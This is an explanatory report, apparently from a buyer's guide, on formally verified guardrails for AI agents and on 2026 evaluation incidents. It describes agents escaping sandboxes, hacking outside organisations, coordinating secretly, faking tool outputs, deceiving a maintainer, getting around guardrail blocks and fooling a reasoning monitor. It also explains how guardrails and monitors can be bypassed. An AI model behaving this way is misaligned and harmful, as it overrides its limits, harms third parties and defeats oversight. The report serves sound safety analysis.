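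Now suppose the company adds a tool that creates shortcuts, which are file system entries that point to other files. The agent puts a shortcut to the payroll file in /work and reads it. The path begins with "/work/", so the guardrail allows the read, and the agent receives the payroll file. The theorem is still true, since every path in the list begins with "/work/". But the model has no action for creating shortcuts, and in it a file's path is the same as its location.

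The engineers could add the new action and rewrite the specification to refer to where each file is stored. The second step of the induction would then fail, revealing the fault before an attacker found it. They could fix the guardrail by making it work out where a path leads before checking it. The new theorem would still not cover actions missing from the model, such as starting another program that opens files itself.

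The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a theorem to hold of the running system but that nobody has proved correct. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, traces the idea to Rushby's 1981 work. Here the trusted base includes the file system, the hardware and the program that checked the proof.

### An AI that can issue any action

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney use the same approach on PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. They write their model in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The model represents the AI as a procedure that has no code and returns an action. Because only the action's type is specified, Dafny accepts a proof only if it holds for every action of that type.

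There are two descriptions of the framework. The abstract model is simple enough for a person to review, and the operational model follows the framework's main loop in more detail. The soundness theorem has two premises:

1. *The abstract model is safe.* Whatever actions the AI issues, every step obeys the policy.
2. *The implementation refines the abstract model.* The two start in matching states. Each step of the implementation matches an abstract step with the same action and a corresponding effect, and if the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the implementation's.

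The proof of the theorem starts with an arbitrary run of the implementation. The second premise gives a matching abstract run, one step at a time. Every step of the abstract run obeys the policy by the first premise, so the implementation's run does too, by the last part of the second premise. For the folder guardrail, the real code might also keep a history and count errors. A refinement proof would show that these details never lead to a read that the simple model would refuse.

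The "implementation" in the theorem is the operational model, which is a mathematical description. The Dafny compiler produces the Python program that runs. The result applies to that program only if every outside effect passes through the checked interface, which a direct call to the operating system would bypass.

Developers can easily be wrong about whether a guardrail checks every path from an agent to the system. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system that checks agents' tool calls. An early version of the paper claimed that all 123 paths passed through a check, but the developer withdrew the claim after a rebuilt test counted 59 paths, of which 43 had a check.

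PocketFlow's interface has four types of action. The policy allows reads only under the workspace folder, tool calls only to approved tools, and steps only up to a fixed limit. The proved property about reads is only that each allowed path starts with the folder's name, as in the example above, so other software must ensure that the path leads to a file in the folder.

The guarantee is strong because the interface is narrow. If the approved tools included a general-purpose shell, which can do almost anything, the same theorem would show only that the agent had used an approved tool. Moon and Varshney acknowledge this limit and also note that frameworks with more types of action will need longer proofs.

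### A property that says nothing

A deployed system with such a proof can fail in three ways, according to Moon and Varshney:

- The refinement proof may not go through. Dafny detects this by refusing to accept it.
- An outside effect may bypass the checked interface.
- The policy may not capture what its authors intended.

Dafny can't detect the second or third failure. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) points out that a system can enforce its policy correctly and still have safety gaps.

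The third failure occurred in one of Moon and Varshney's experiments. They used language models to write the formal specifications from a fixed template. One test program was an agent that could read only documents on an approved list. The template had a list of tool calls and a list of approved tools, but nothing for documents. In one configuration, the language model was given the program's code when it wrote the property. It did not count reading a document as a tool call, so it left the list of tool calls empty.

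The template's property was that every tool call in the list is to an approved tool. An empty list satisfies this property vacuously, meaning that the property holds only because there are no calls for it to apply to. Dafny accepted the proof, which did not restrict the documents the agent could read.

The specification had also passed three checks meant to catch bad specifications. The first confirmed that Dafny could parse it. The second confirmed that verification failed when most of the proof's content was removed, and the third confirmed that it failed when a deliberate error was introduced. These checks covered other parts of the proof and did not test whether the list could contain anything. Moon and Varshney propose adding a check for that. When the language model could not see the code, it recorded document reads as tool calls, so the property did restrict those reads, although under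 a misleading name.

People make similar mistakes. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) reports errors in the specifications of verified code from Amazon Web Services. Some had lasted for years, even though a measure of how much code the specifications exercised had shown signs of trouble. The researchers found several by looking for conclusions that the program could never reach.

### Judging a command by its effects

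Many agents need a shell, where the text of a command can be a poor guide to what it will do. A one-line command can start a script that opens files and contacts other computers. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a guardrail that runs the command first and decides afterwards whether to keep the results:

1. A component called Isolate runs the command in a temporary layer on top of the file system and holds back its network requests.
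2. Isolate records the program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open files, make connections and so on.
3. It translates them into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as reading, copying and uploading.
4. A policy engine written in Lean, a programming language and proof checker, allows or denies each action.
5. If the policy allows them all, Tether makes the changes permanent and sends the network requests. Otherwise it discards them.

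Tether also keeps a label on each file. Suppose an agent may upload a status report but not the company's inventory. If the agent copies the inventory into the report, Tether changes the report's label to "Sensitive" and denies an upload command that it would have allowed before the copy. The label carries over no matter how many times the data is copied.

Isolate can't observe what happens inside a program, so it treats any program that reads one file and then writes another as having moved data between them. This causes some false alarms but avoids missing real transfers. Every guardrail that classifies programs by their behaviour involves a similar trade-off between false alarms and misses. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can block every program with a given dangerous behaviour and no others, unless the definition of the behaviour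 is trivial. The folder guardrail avoids this problem only because it checks the text of a path, not the behaviour of a program.

The policy that Sistla and colleagues tested has 24 rules. They proved in Lean that it satisfies seven invariants, which are properties that hold throughout every run the policy allows.

| Invariant | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| No secret access | Secret data never enters the agent's context, if there was none there at the start |
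| No tainted escalation | An agent that has seen sensitive, secret or untrusted data can't gain extra privileges |
| System integrity | The agent can't change protected system files, apart from listed exceptions |
| No tainted protected edits | An agent that has seen such data can't change the excepted files either, apart from caches |
| No exfiltration | Secret data stays on local hosts, and sensitive data reaches only those and the application's own services |
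| Host blocklist | No data reaches a blocked host |
| Host allowlist | If there is an allowlist, the agent can use only local hosts, the application's services and hosts declared for the task |

The invariants hold for runs of any length. A language model wrote the proofs, which is acceptable because Lean checks them. But the proofs apply to abstract actions, and nobody has proved that Isolate translates system calls into those actions correctly. The trusted base therefore includes Isolate, along with the operating system's kernel, the network proxy and Lean itself. Trusting the kernel alone is a large assumption. Moon and Varshney cite a Linux kernel flaw, disclosed in April 2026, that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade.

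The guarantees also depend on the labels. Tether treats a file as public unless a rule labels it otherwise. If a company forgot to label its customer database export, the agent could upload the file to a permitted host without violating any of the seven invariants.

### What "100%" covers

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded runs from two sets of coding-agent tasks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. They compared it with Auto Mode, a monitor in Claude Code that uses a language model to review proposed commands. In these tests, the model was Claude Sonnet 5. They ran Auto Mode with its default rules and again after giving it Tether's policy.

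| Monitor | Benchmark | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| Tether | LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | MonitoringBenchHonest | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | LinuxArena | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given the policy | MonitoringBenchHonest | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
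| Auto Mode, given the policy | LinuxArena | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Overall, Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and 4.7% of harmless ones. Auto Mode blocked 91.6% of harmful runs and 9.7% of harmless ones with its default rules, and 89.2% and 3.5% with the policy. Most of Tether's advantage comes from MonitoringBenchHonest. On LinuxArena, Auto Mode with the policy missed only two attacks and interrupted a third as many harmless runs as Tether did. Auto Mode consistently failed to detect attacks hidden inside scripts, and it could give different verdicts on the same run.

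Of Tether's 74 false positives, 50 were unrequested edits to protected files, and seven were requests to undeclared hosts. Sistla and colleagues reasonably regard these denials as correct under the policy. The other 17 mostly show the limits of tracing system calls. For example, a command that searches every file on the computer also opens the secret ones, and Tether then treats the agent as having read them.

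The 344 runs are a selection from the benchmarks. Sistla and colleagues left out runs that depended on outside services they couldn't imitate and runs they couldn't replay to the end. From the rest, they kept only those in which every action ran in the foreground and had effects that Tether could model, which excluded runs with background processes or database operations. They also classed as out of scope any attack that broke no rule about the flow of data, such as putting malicious code in a file the agent was allowed to edit.

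Sistla and colleagues do not state how many harmful runs they excluded in total. They report that catching 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs requires an understanding of content that no formal monitor has. A stricter policy that blocked all background processes and database access could intercept another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively. It is unclear which set of runs these percentages are based on, and they do not report how often the stricter policy would interrupt harmless work.

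The exclusions could greatly inflate the score. If a quarter of all harmful runs broke no rule and Tether stopped none of them, a score of 100% within scope would become 75% overall. The exclusions also affect the comparison with Auto Mode, which might recognise a malicious edit by reading it but had no chance to in this test. Leaving out attacks that break no rule makes a perfect score less surprising. It mainly shows that Isolate traced the remaining attacks well enough for the policy to apply.

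If the 344 runs were a random, independent sample, the zero-failure bound on Tether's miss rate would be 0.9%. But MonitoringBenchHonest has only four harmful tasks, so many of its 199 harmful runs are variations on the same few aims.

The team had also revised the policy over several rounds using benchmark runs. In each round, a language model proposed a policy, the team tried it on the runs to find rules to improve, and Lean checked the seven invariants again. They stopped when the policy satisfied the invariants without blocking too much harmless work. They report no runs held back for the final test, so the false-positive rate on a new customer's tasks could be higher than 4.7%. The proofs ensured that no change made to reduce false alarms broke an invariant.

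### Attacking the unproved parts

Sistla and colleagues used two methods to look for faults in Isolate. One was fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs. Their fuzzer created random sequences of file operations for which it knew the correct labels. It carried out each operation by a randomly chosen method and compared Tether's decision with the correct one.

Tether was also red-teamed with adaptive attacks. An agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash tried to leak a sensitive file in five tasks and to change a protected file in another five. It had up to 15 rounds per task, and a second model discarded any action outside Tether's scope. Over three versions of Tether, the attack success rate fell from 40% to 0%.

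One of the gaps involved hard links, which give a file a second name and are similar to the shortcut that defeated the folder guardrail. Isolate had not reported some of the agent's actions, so the policy engine made correct decisions about an incomplete list. Faults of this kind can't make the seven theorems false, and proving more about the policy would not have revealed them.

The last version's score is modest evidence on its own. Ten tasks without a success give an upper bound of 26% on the success rate, even if the tasks are independent, and the team had already used the experiment to find and repair faults. The score is more informative when combined with the proofs. Red-teamers can concentrate on Tether's trusted base and on what the policy omits, whereas with a classifier they have to search for weaknesses anywhere in its behaviour. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure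 Systems* (2009) points out that any successful attack on a proven system must contradict at least one of the proof's assumptions. A list of those assumptions is therefore a good test plan, and also useful to attackers.

Repairs are also more reliable. When Isolate misses a type of link, engineers can add that type and be fairly confident that the same trick will not work again. A classifier may still miss a similar attack after someone retrains it or rewrites its instructions.

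### Assuming that the description matches the action

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem that depends even more openly on an assumption. The agent must describe each action in a fixed format. The system turns the description into a logical formula and combines it with the current state and a set of safety rules called axioms. A program called a solver then checks whether they can all be true together. If they contradict each other, the system blocks the action.

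The proof is again by induction. If the solver finds a contradiction, nothing happens and the state remains safe. If it finds none, the proof relies on the assumption, called "Structured Intent Fidelity", that the real action matches the checked description "without executing unmodeled side-effects". The tool that created a shortcut in the earlier example would violate this assumption. Wu and colleagues describe translating open-ended language into formal terms as an unsolved research problem.

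Other systems have a similar gap between words and formal records. *NOMOS* (2026) notes that VeriGuard, which proves its policy code correct, still uses a language model to turn the agent's data into the policy's inputs. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar and colleagues used a language model to help write the formal policy and corrected the result by hand. Their proofs would not detect an error made in writing that policy.

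In the main test by Wu and colleagues, agents tried to move too much money by splitting a payment or changing the daily limit. The guardrail stopped every attempt by the five models that produced valid runs, and it blocked no legitimate transfers. Its two formal conditions were that total transfers stay within the limit of 500 and that only a highly privileged user can change the limit. These conditions directly rule out the attacks tested. Neither condition restricts the recipient, so an agent could send 400 to a thief and satisfy both.

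Wu and colleagues present their experiments as illustrations. They also state that the system proves that its written axioms are not violated, which is different from proving that no unsafe behaviour occurs. The title *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* could easily give a buyer a different impression.

### Where verified systems have failed

Earlier verified software shows how often such assumptions fail in practice. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs:

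| Location | Bugs | Example of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | The specification did not rule out carrying out a request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tools could accept an incorrect program |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |

The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols in more than eight months of looking. Unverified systems of this kind often have protocol bugs, so the proofs probably prevented many faults. The 16 bugs they did find were all at the edges of the verified code, in components that typically had only a few hundred lines. They built a testing toolkit that focused on these components, and it detected 13 of the 16.

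Studies of other verified software found a similar pattern. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports no bugs in the verified parts of CompCert, which translates C code into machine instructions. The known problems were in its specification and in trusted but unverified parts, especially the last stage, which prints the instructions.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent spent a weekend attacking a compression library verified in Lean. More than 105 million test runs revealed no memory faults in the verified code. They did expose a serious one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses, and a way to crash the library through a part that nobody had verified. A guardrail built in Lean would have the same runtime in its trusted base.

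The word "verified" can also mislead readers about how much anyone has proved. Symbolic Software (2026), which is in dispute with the developers of a cryptography library, reports that the library's formal specification computed a different function from the one in the official standard. It also says the developers had told the proof checker to accept the relevant module without proof, while a status page listed the module as verified. A completed proof would only have shown that the code matched the wrong specification.

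Even a complete proof of the right property applies only to the verified program. A buyer still needs evidence that this program is the one running, and the kind of attestation that Jin and colleagues built can supply it.

### Actions and meanings

Engineers can specify and prove the property "The agent sends nothing to a host outside this list" because a program can check it by looking at the destination of each connection. "The agent discloses nothing confidential" is harder to specify because it depends on meaning. Whether a sentence discloses a planned merger depends on what its readers already know, and an agent can reveal the merger without copying a word from any file.

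Labels can turn part of the second property into the first. Once Tether's agent has read a file labelled "Sensitive", its context carries that label, and the policy stops it from sending anything to outside hosts. This blocks paraphrases of the file as well as copies. But it also blocks harmless messages, and it protects only labelled information. Tether starts each run with the agent's context labelled public, so a secret the user typed into the request would have no protection.

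Some harm involves no forbidden action. Sankar and colleagues note that no check on tool calls can stop harm contained in the agent's reply. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and deception from their method for the same reason. Sistla and colleagues suggest adding a trusted classifier that reads content and passes its judgement to the policy engine. The guarantee would then hold only when the classifier was right, and the classifier's error rate would still have to be estimated from tests.

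### Whether proofs weaken as models improve

Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee "does not weaken with model capability" because it depends on whether the formal description matches the running code, and a more capable model changes neither. This is true of the theorem. The folder proof covers every possible sequence of reads, so a better model has no new sequence to try, whereas a red-team score offers no comparable guarantee.

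The claim is less convincing about the deployed system. More capable models are better at finding places where the description and the code differ, and evidence of this accumulated during 2026. An AI agent found the flaw in Lean's runtime. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another flaw, which the firm found while using GPT-5.6. Lean's compiled code gave a different answer from the logical definition of the same function, and the firm used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean did list the additional assumption behind the result, so a careful reader could have noticed that the proof relied on the compiler.

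Two faults in Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, were more serious because they let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. According to release notes from Lean (2026), a researcher found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The second became public through a forged disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous mathematical problem. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that the forgery listed no extra assumptions and also passed an independent checker. According to Lean, it passed by exploiting a separate bug in that checker. Both projects fixed their faults quickly, but Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, expects more faults because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

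These kernel faults matter when the person or AI that wrote the proof has a reason to cheat. They would not help an agent escape a guardrail whose proof is honest. According to the study of CompCert, it is unlikely that anyone would run into a checker bug by accident and prove something false without noticing. A seller who uses a capable model to write proofs, and rewards it only when the checker accepts them, has less reason to trust an accepted proof.

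Better models can also do more damage within the rules. A weak agent trying to sabotage a program might have to delete protected files, which Tether's policy forbids. A stronger one could make a small change to code it is allowed to edit and leave a flaw that reviewers miss. The seven invariants would hold in both cases but would prevent only the first attack.

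## Whether a result holds for the deployed system

A proof applies to a running system only while its assumptions hold, and test results have a similar weakness. A seller tests one system on one day, and the buyer later runs another. To get from "the tested system passed" to "the deployed system is contained", a buyer needs four further premises:

| Premise | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Same system | The model, guardrail, harness and settings are the versions that the seller tested |
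| Same reach | The agent has the same tools, permissions and network access, and the boundary is where the testers believed it was |
| Similar use | The customer's tasks and attackers resemble those in the test |
| Same behaviour | The model acts the same way whether or not it can tell that it is in a test |

A high score on a scripted test is not evidence that the result holds for the deployed system. In the summer of 2026, several leading AI developers found that they had misjudged how far the agents in their own tests could reach.

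### One added tool

Suppose a company's agent answers employees' questions. It can search documents, read customer records and reply in a chat window. Testers hide instructions in the documents telling the agent to send customer records to an outside address. They run 300 attacks and no record leaves the company, so the zero-failure bound on the leak rate is 1%.

The company then gives the agent a tool for sending email and changes nothing else. In the earlier test, the agent had no way to send anything outside, so the leak rate would have been zero even if it had obeyed every hidden instruction. Suppose the logs show that in 30 of the 300 runs it looked up the records and then reported that it couldn't send them. With the email tool, all 30 attempts might succeed, which would make the leak rate 10%, ten times the bound the company was relying on.

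The bound was correct for the agent without email. The company can't get a new one from the old logs, because the model reads its tool list in every prompt and may respond differently to the hidden instructions when the list includes email. The guardrail may also have no rule for email. The company has to rerun the attacks with email and the other tools connected, because the danger comes from combining email with access to customer records, which a test of email alone would miss.

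### Changes of version and settings

Two versions of a model can share a name and behave differently. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, a 2026 model. The first was trained with exercises that rewarded it for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of getting around it, and the second was trained without them. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. Tests had shown slightly worse conduct than in the first version, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor conduct. A buyer with results for the first version would have had little reason to expect the second to behave differently.

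The same settings can also become unsafe if the model becomes more capable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used to give agents open internet access in some hacking tests because it considered the risk acceptable. AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved.

Several changes to a system can together create a security gap, even if each looks harmless. OpenAI concludes from its own research environment that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough, and recommends having AI agents continuously attack a system to check that its guarantees still hold.

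### The evaluation that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, could hack. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the evaluation environment as secure. Each run had its own sandbox with no direct internet access, and agents obtained software through services inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI designed these controls to prevent unauthorised outgoing traffic and to keep the agents' network activity visible. To measure the models' full abilities, it had switched off the classifiers its products use to block dangerous hacking requests, so safety depended heavily on the sandbox and network controls.

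On 8 July, agents got past the boundary by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a supporting service. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them pass their tests. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 workers in its production dataset service, gained administrator access to a computer cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. In its forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

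Hugging Face was the first to report the intrusion, on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert about unusual internal activity. Its investigators connected that activity to the intrusion on 20 July, 12 days after the agents first reached the internet.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings:

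- **Late May.** An internal team observed an agent using an improvised message board, and also instances of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June.** A security tool detected scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue.
- **5 July.** After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the supporting service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the known flaws and resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July.

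The June alert shows that a system can detect a problem without stopping it. The July repair shows that a service can pass a few tests and still fail later. On 6 July, the rebuilt service rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses, but about 35 hours later an agent reached one.

In its review, OpenAI concluded that blocking direct internet access was not enough when agents could reach the internet indirectly through shared services. It also found that its monitoring of models' written reasoning had focused on internal coding work and needed to cover research evaluations too. OpenAI has since added independent layers of network control and extended the monitoring.

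The choice of tasks mattered too. No model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the evaluation's 898 tasks, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had more time to reason. A demonstration made of short, solvable tasks would rarely create these conditions, but a customer might create them by accident, for example by asking for a file that no longer exists.

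METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, carried out an outside investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Testing one agent in one sandbox could not have revealed this collaboration. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately produced false tool outputs, although the examples the investigators saw were easy to spot. The investigators found no successful changes to the source of the transcripts. Their investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's technical report.

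### Other tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment run by Irregular, a testing firm, had left a connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed, and nor had the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by then.

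Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concludes that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that configuration before every evaluation, to have the model try to escape under close supervision, and to confirm that each task has a solution.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A random sample of 3,000 of these runs would have had about an 88% chance of containing no incident. Yet 3,000 runs without an incident would be enough to claim a failure rate below 0.1%.

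The first count was also incomplete because Anthropic's search had missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers, then ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

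The overall rate of 8% hides large differences between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier one had left online. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. In *Incident Report*, a blog post about the study, Willison (2026) calls the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and disabled classifiers. AISI says it had not anticipated their extent or severity. Its general security monitoring raised the alarm three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour.

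Less information is available about the other cases. According to CTV News, Meta said that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service after Irregular mistakenly left internet access open. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites unnamed sources who identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had changed the company's internal systems. eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* reports that Irregular denied any sandbox escape or sophisticated action, and that Meta had not disclosed whether the incident exposed any data.

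Google confirmed three intrusions by Gemini during tests that Irregular ran in May. According to a news report quoted by Willison, Google said the model stopped each time it determined that it had entered a real company's systems. Google had known about the intrusions since July but did not disclose them until a newspaper asked.

The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) cites Frontier Security, a US firm, as saying that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had broken out of a British government testing environment. This third-party account is weaker evidence than a developer's account of its own records.

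### Testing guardrails on the records of an incident

OpenAI's technical report states that the guardrails in its products "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". OpenAI ran the tests itself, and the evidence differs for each guardrail.

The first guardrail is the set of classifiers that screen for dangerous hacking. OpenAI reports that they would have flagged the models' high-risk outputs in this evaluation, which is likely because the evaluation consists of hacking tasks. But flagging those outputs does not show that the classifiers would detect an agent leaving its boundary during ordinary office work.

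The second is the combination of harness and standing instructions used in products. After the incident, OpenAI created a new evaluation to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the product configuration could reduce this tendency to less than 1% of its original level. OpenAI does not give the original level. If it were 50%, the reduced rate could still be almost 0.5%, or about six agents out of 1,200, and one success may be enough when agents share what they find.

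The third is auto-review, in which another model checks tool calls that need special permission. OpenAI ran it on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI calls this result preliminary too. OpenAI does not say how many records it used, how it decided which actions were dangerous, or how often auto-review flags harmless actions.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI expanded that monitoring after studying the incident, so the incident is not an independent test of it. An early alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and in June the staff let the evaluation continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

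Anthropic ran similar tests on its first three incidents and published more detail. Auto mode, a guardrail in Anthropic's coding product, reviews each proposed action. The offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards.

| Guardrail | Mythos 5 incident | Opus 4.7 incident | Internal research model incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking classifiers, share of turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
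| Auto mode, share of actions blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, share of actions flagged | About 1% | About 50% | Incident flagged, no rate given |

When the classifiers were also given the instructions, they flagged each run near the start, probably because the instructions describe a hacking exercise. Anthropic had already said in July that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. The classifier results support that statement, but auto mode would have stopped only two of the three incidents. Anthropic suggests the third looked too much like a normal exercise.

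The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning described the environment as a simulation, and the monitor accepted that description. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the share of flagged actions rose to about 50%. The test exposed a weakness that Anthropic could then work on.

Like other replays, these tests don't show what the agent would have done after a block. In a few live continuations, Mythos 5 often tried to get around auto mode's blocks, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. The tests also don't give a false-positive rate. Anthropic does not use the classifiers or auto mode in its hacking evaluations because they flag so much. To support a claim about future incidents, a developer would need to freeze the guardrail's version before testing it on incidents it had not studied and on a large sample of harmless work.

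### When a model believes it is in a test

A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would with a customer. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* found no confirmed sabotage by four leading models acting as coding assistants on safety research. That result applies to real laboratories only if the models would behave the same way there.

This problem affects the agent's model and any guardrail that relies on a model's judgement, but not fixed rules like those in AEGIS.

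In the 2026 incidents, models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as simulated. Anthropic later gave several models transcripts of two of these incidents, each ending just before a harmful step, and asked whether the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5.1 correctly identified the systems as real about 65% of the time for one transcript and 79% for the other. Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so no more than about 22% of the time.

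Anthropic also built a simulated version of the hacking exercises in which the only solution was outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had expressed the belief that at least part of the situation was fake. If such a belief makes harm more likely, an obviously artificial test could make a model look worse than it would be in deployment. Anthropic is cautious about these rates for this reason, and because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

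What a model writes about its situation may not explain its actions. Anthropic edited the record of the real Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that harm was more likely but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. In reruns from the original record, it acted against the company's systems about 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed the rate (67%). A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and most of what remained was harmless reading. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

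Testers can run each case on a product in several versions that differ only in how realistic they look or in what the operator has authorised. If the agent behaves the same way in all of them, the result is more likely to hold when a customer uses the product. If its behaviour changes, the average score could be misleading.

### Whether failed tests say anything about products

Developers reasonably reply that the incidents happened in unusual tests, where agents had orders to hack, some tasks were impossible, and some of the usual safeguards were off. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI has seen no clear sign of it outside testing. These are good reasons not to apply the measured rates to products, for example by concluding from AISI's results that one in five customers' agents will attack strangers.

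However, the control that failed was the boundary, which OpenAI had not switched off. Businesses that put an agent in a sandbox rely on the same kind of control. They can also misconfigure it, as a specialist testing firm did in its work for both Anthropic and Meta.

The behaviour also occurs outside hacking exercises. Anthropic simulated ordinary work in software engineering, data engineering and system operations, using tasks that an agent could not complete without probing or crossing a sandbox boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The automated auditor may have raised these rates too. The newest models did much better, which is another reason to check which version a customer will receive.

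If changing the harness and standing instructions can alter the rate of misconduct a hundredfold, a bad result from a research configuration is weak evidence about a product, but so is a good result from a demonstration configuration about a customer's system. A seller who dismisses the incidents on these grounds still has to show that the demonstrated system matches the one the customer will run.

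## How far to discount a vendor's own results

Much of what a buyer knows about a guardrail comes from tests that its vendor ran and chose to publish. A good result from such a test deserves some weight, but less than the same result from an independent tester. How much less depends on what the vendor controlled.

### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. For a vendor's test, it is:

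(chance of this published result if the guardrail is good) / (chance of this published result if the guardrail is weak)

If a vendor is as likely to publish a pass for a weak guardrail as for a strong one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the pass gives the buyer no evidence that the guardrail is strong. A weak guardrail may be unlikely to pass any one test, but a vendor that runs many tests may still be very likely to get a pass it can publish.

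The buyer combines the ratio with an initial estimate, using Bayes' rule:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 30% chance means odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

The discount is the gap between the likelihood ratio the result would have if the vendor had committed in advance to a single run and its actual ratio, which accounts for everything the vendor was free to do. A buyer can apply the discount without accusing the vendor of lying, because a vendor can publish only true statements and still give the buyer almost no evidence.

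### A worked example

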